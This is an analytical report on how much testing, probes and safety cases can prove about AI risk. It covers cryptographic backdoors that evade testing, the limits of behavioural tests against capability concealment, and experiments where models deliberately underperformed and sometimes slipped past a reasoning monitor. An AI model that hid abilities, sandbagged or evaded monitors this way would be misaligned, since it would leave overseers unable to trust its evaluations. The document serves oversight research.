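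An overseer can still draw a conclusion from clean tests if they can limit how much real use might differ from the tests. Suppose no kind of situation is more than r times as common in use as in tests, and the model behaves the same way in the same situation. The failure rate in use is then at most r times the rate in tests, so the 95% limit becomes 3r/(ns). With 10,000 clean tests, perfect detection and r = 10, the limit is 0.3%. In the example, r is 1,000 and the limit is 30%, which is too high to be useful. Sampling the tests from real use brings r down to 1, as long as the model can't tell it is being tested.

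Evaluators can also choose tests deliberately, such as testing in snow if they suspect it causes problems. Srivastava has a separate bound for evaluators who choose each test based on earlier results, but it is much weaker. It relies on triggers scattered so unpredictably that no choice of tests finds them more reliably than chance, and on average such triggers are no more common in use than in tests. With triggers at 1 in 100,000, the guaranteed error after 10,000 tests is about 0.0002%. This is too weak to rule out skilled evaluators finding triggers that have a recognisable pattern.

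Srivastava's construction uses cryptography to hide a backdoor from testing. The model misbehaves only when one part of the input is a kind of password for the other. Someone with a secret key can produce such inputs, but an evaluator without the key has practically no chance of finding one. The result assumes that the evaluator can't run the model's password check separately, and it relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It concerns deliberate backdoors, and Srivastava doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces anything like them.

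### Estimating the risk with an internal probe

A probe that reads the model's activations may recognise a trigger even when the model's output looks normal. Srivastava gives a number of samples that is supposed to be enough to estimate the risk in use:

(18 / (γ²e²)) × ln(12/η)

Here e is the largest acceptable error, η is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and γ is the probe's catch rate on triggers minus its false alarm rate. In the running example, γ is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. The formula then requires about 1.4 million samples from real use, and as many from tests, to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within a tenth of a percentage point would require a hundred times as many.

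These numbers aren't a guarantee, because the proof contains an error. The formula for the average loss on triggered inputs is missing a factor, so it is not unbiased as the proof assumes. If 1% of runs in the example contain a trigger and all of those cause harm, the true risk is 1%, but the estimate would approach −1.5% as the overseer collected more data.

Srivastava's method for estimating how often triggers occur works if the probe's error rates are known exactly. The overseer subtracts the 5% false alarm rate from the share of runs flagged and divides by 0.85. If 5.85% of runs are flagged, the estimate is 1%. But if the false alarm rate were actually 5.1%, a true trigger rate of 1% would produce an estimate of 1.12%. This error of 0.12 percentage points is larger than a 0.1% risk limit, and more samples would not reduce it. The method also needs samples from real use, so it can't show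 before deployment that a model is safe.

### Why passing a test sets no maximum

The overseer may also want to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as break into a bank's computers. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, asks what a test can establish about this. The theory describes every model, judge or monitor by which inputs it can't tell apart. The groups of such inputs make up its partition, and everything it does depends only on which group an input is in.

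Mahran's example is a judge who grades solutions to maths problems. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. The judge looks only at the final answer, so its partition has ten groups. In the "echo test", the judge sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to it, meaning any reply with the same final answer. Three models take the test:

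- One reads both the reasoning and the answer. It can pass by always replying with valid reasoning and the same final answer.
- One reads only the answer. It gives exactly the same replies and also passes.
- One reads only the answer and mistakes every 8 for a 3. It has to give the same reply to both, so it fails on at least one of them.

A pass on all 20 solutions therefore shows that a model can tell apart at least everything the judge can, since a model can't respond to a difference it doesn't detect. It sets no maximum, because a model can ignore any extra differences it detects. Mahran proves that no other test this judge could grade would show more about what the model can distinguish.

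Failing the test is poor evidence of concealment. The model that mistakes 8 for 3 fails without hiding anything, while a model that hides its ability to read the reasoning passes. If a second judge also checks the reasoning, the concealing model starts to fail on flawed solutions, but so does the model that really can't read reasoning, and their replies are still identical. A pass can therefore establish more when the judge is better, but no judge of behaviour can distinguish a weak model from a perfect imitation of one.

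The same reasoning applies to probes. Suppose a model represents two situations as the pairs of numbers (3, 1) and (3, −1), and a probe reads only the first number. The probe gives both situations the same score, although the model represents them differently. Identical scores therefore don't prove that the model fails to distinguish two situations, though different scores would prove that it does distinguish them. The overseer can conclude that a distinction is absent from the representation only if the probe loses none of the representation's information, and even then the model may represent the distinction elsewhere.

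Mahran also shows when an extra source of evidence helps. Suppose a model can write anything in its reasoning, but the overseer checks that reasoning against a file log the model can't alter. The model can then hide only what the log doesn't record. For example, it can't hide that it deleted a file, but it can give a false reason for deleting it.

### How far the partition theory applies

The theory is exact because it makes strong assumptions. A model's reply must depend only on the current input, not on earlier tests, and the model must distinguish two inputs either completely or not at all. Real models often partly distinguish two inputs, and Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to such cases. Randomness is less of a problem, because a model that can't tell two inputs apart has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing on both by luck, and at most a 1 in 1,024 chance if the evaluator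 tests each input five times.

A bigger difficulty is that copying counts as telling inputs apart, so a language model that can repeat its prompt passes the echo test whether or not it understands any of the text. Mahran accepts this and distinguishes discrimination from competence. For most language models, the minimum that an echo test establishes is therefore correct but nearly useless. The claim that there is no maximum matters much more in practice.

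That claim concerns what a model could do in principle. To do it, a model would need a motive and enough knowledge of its evaluator. Mahran recounts experiments by Li, Phuong and Siegel in which models deliberately underperformed while a monitor read their reasoning. When the models didn't know about the monitor, it approved 2–6% of the successful attempts. When they knew about it and tried to hide what they were doing, it approved 16–36%, so it still caught most of them.

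The limit also applies only when an overseer just watches the behaviour of an unchanged model. Tice and colleagues, whose work Mahran discusses, added random noise to models' weights. The noise significantly raised the score in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark where they had told the model to underperform. Fine-tuning has also recovered abilities that developers had trained a model to hide. An overseer with access to the weights can therefore gather evidence that questioning alone can't provide, although failing to recover an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

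An overseer who works with probabilities doesn't need proof that a model lacks an ability. Suppose they think it 50% likely that a model can carry out a certain attack, and that a model with this ability would have a 2% chance of successfully hiding it in a test. If the model then fails the test, the probability that it has the ability drops to 1.96%. This is a large reduction, but it depends on the 2% estimate. Repeating the test would not lower the probability further if a model that hides its ability once does so every time. To reach 0.1%, the overseer would need good reason to believe that the chance of successful concealment is about 0.1%, which ordinary capability tests don't provide.

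### Numerical confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Test results, monitors' error rates and design features support its claims, which in turn support the conclusion that the developer may deploy the system. Engineers have disagreed for decades about whether to attach a probability to such a conclusion.

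The case against putting numbers on reliability is partly practical. An aviation standards committee quoted by Littlewood and Strigini considered setting numerical limits on software errors but decided that no available method gave trustworthy results at the level required, so its standard relies on good development practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that another standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical systems but says such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, because they think demanding them wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves.

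Littlewood and Strigini still defend numerical estimates. They point out that people who disagree about which practices make a system safe are disagreeing about how often it will fail, which can't be settled without estimating frequencies. If the calculation shows that nobody has good grounds for confidence before deployment, they count that as a benefit of the method. They also want safety cases to separate the claim, such as "the failure rate is below 0.1%", from the confidence that the claim is true. Cheap computing has since made very long tests possible, so the main doubt is now often whether the test set-up and the program that judges the results can be trusted. For an AI agent, resolving that doubt means estimating s.

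Both sides can be right. Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean tests and a monitor that catches 90% of failures, and takes the resulting limit of 0.033% as the risk per run. This assumes that the tests resemble real use, and the developer is 95% sure that they do. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggest handling such doubts conservatively, by assuming that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. The risk per run is then about 5%, or 150 times the figure from the tests.

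So a safety case that reported only the 0.033% would be seriously misleading, as the critics fear. But a safety case without numbers could hide the same weakness, because it would not show that a small doubt about one assumption matters more than all 10,000 tests. The calculation also helps the developer decide what to work on. More tests of the same kind would hardly change the total. If access controls ensured that at most 1% of runs could cause harm even when the tests were unrepresentative, the 5% doubt would add only 0.05%. The total would then be about 0.08%, within a limit of 0.1%.

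Recent work on AI adds assumptions that a safety case should state. Mahran concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model was cooperating. Manheim and Homewood ask developers to document how they supervise a system and how that supervision achieves its purpose, and to say where no existing method is good enough. They warn that a human reviewer can become a formality, with no real power to judge or intervene. A developer can meet all of these demands in words, but to claim a limit such as 0.1%, they must also state the probability that each assumption is false.

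Regulators can also cap the reliability that a safety case may claim. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described British guidelines for nuclear plants under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers who needed a lower overall risk had to add a separate safety mechanism. A similar rule for AI could bar developers from claiming that a monitor catches more than, say, 90% of unsafe runs. To promise a lower risk, a developer would have to restrict what the agent can do or make its mistakes reversible.
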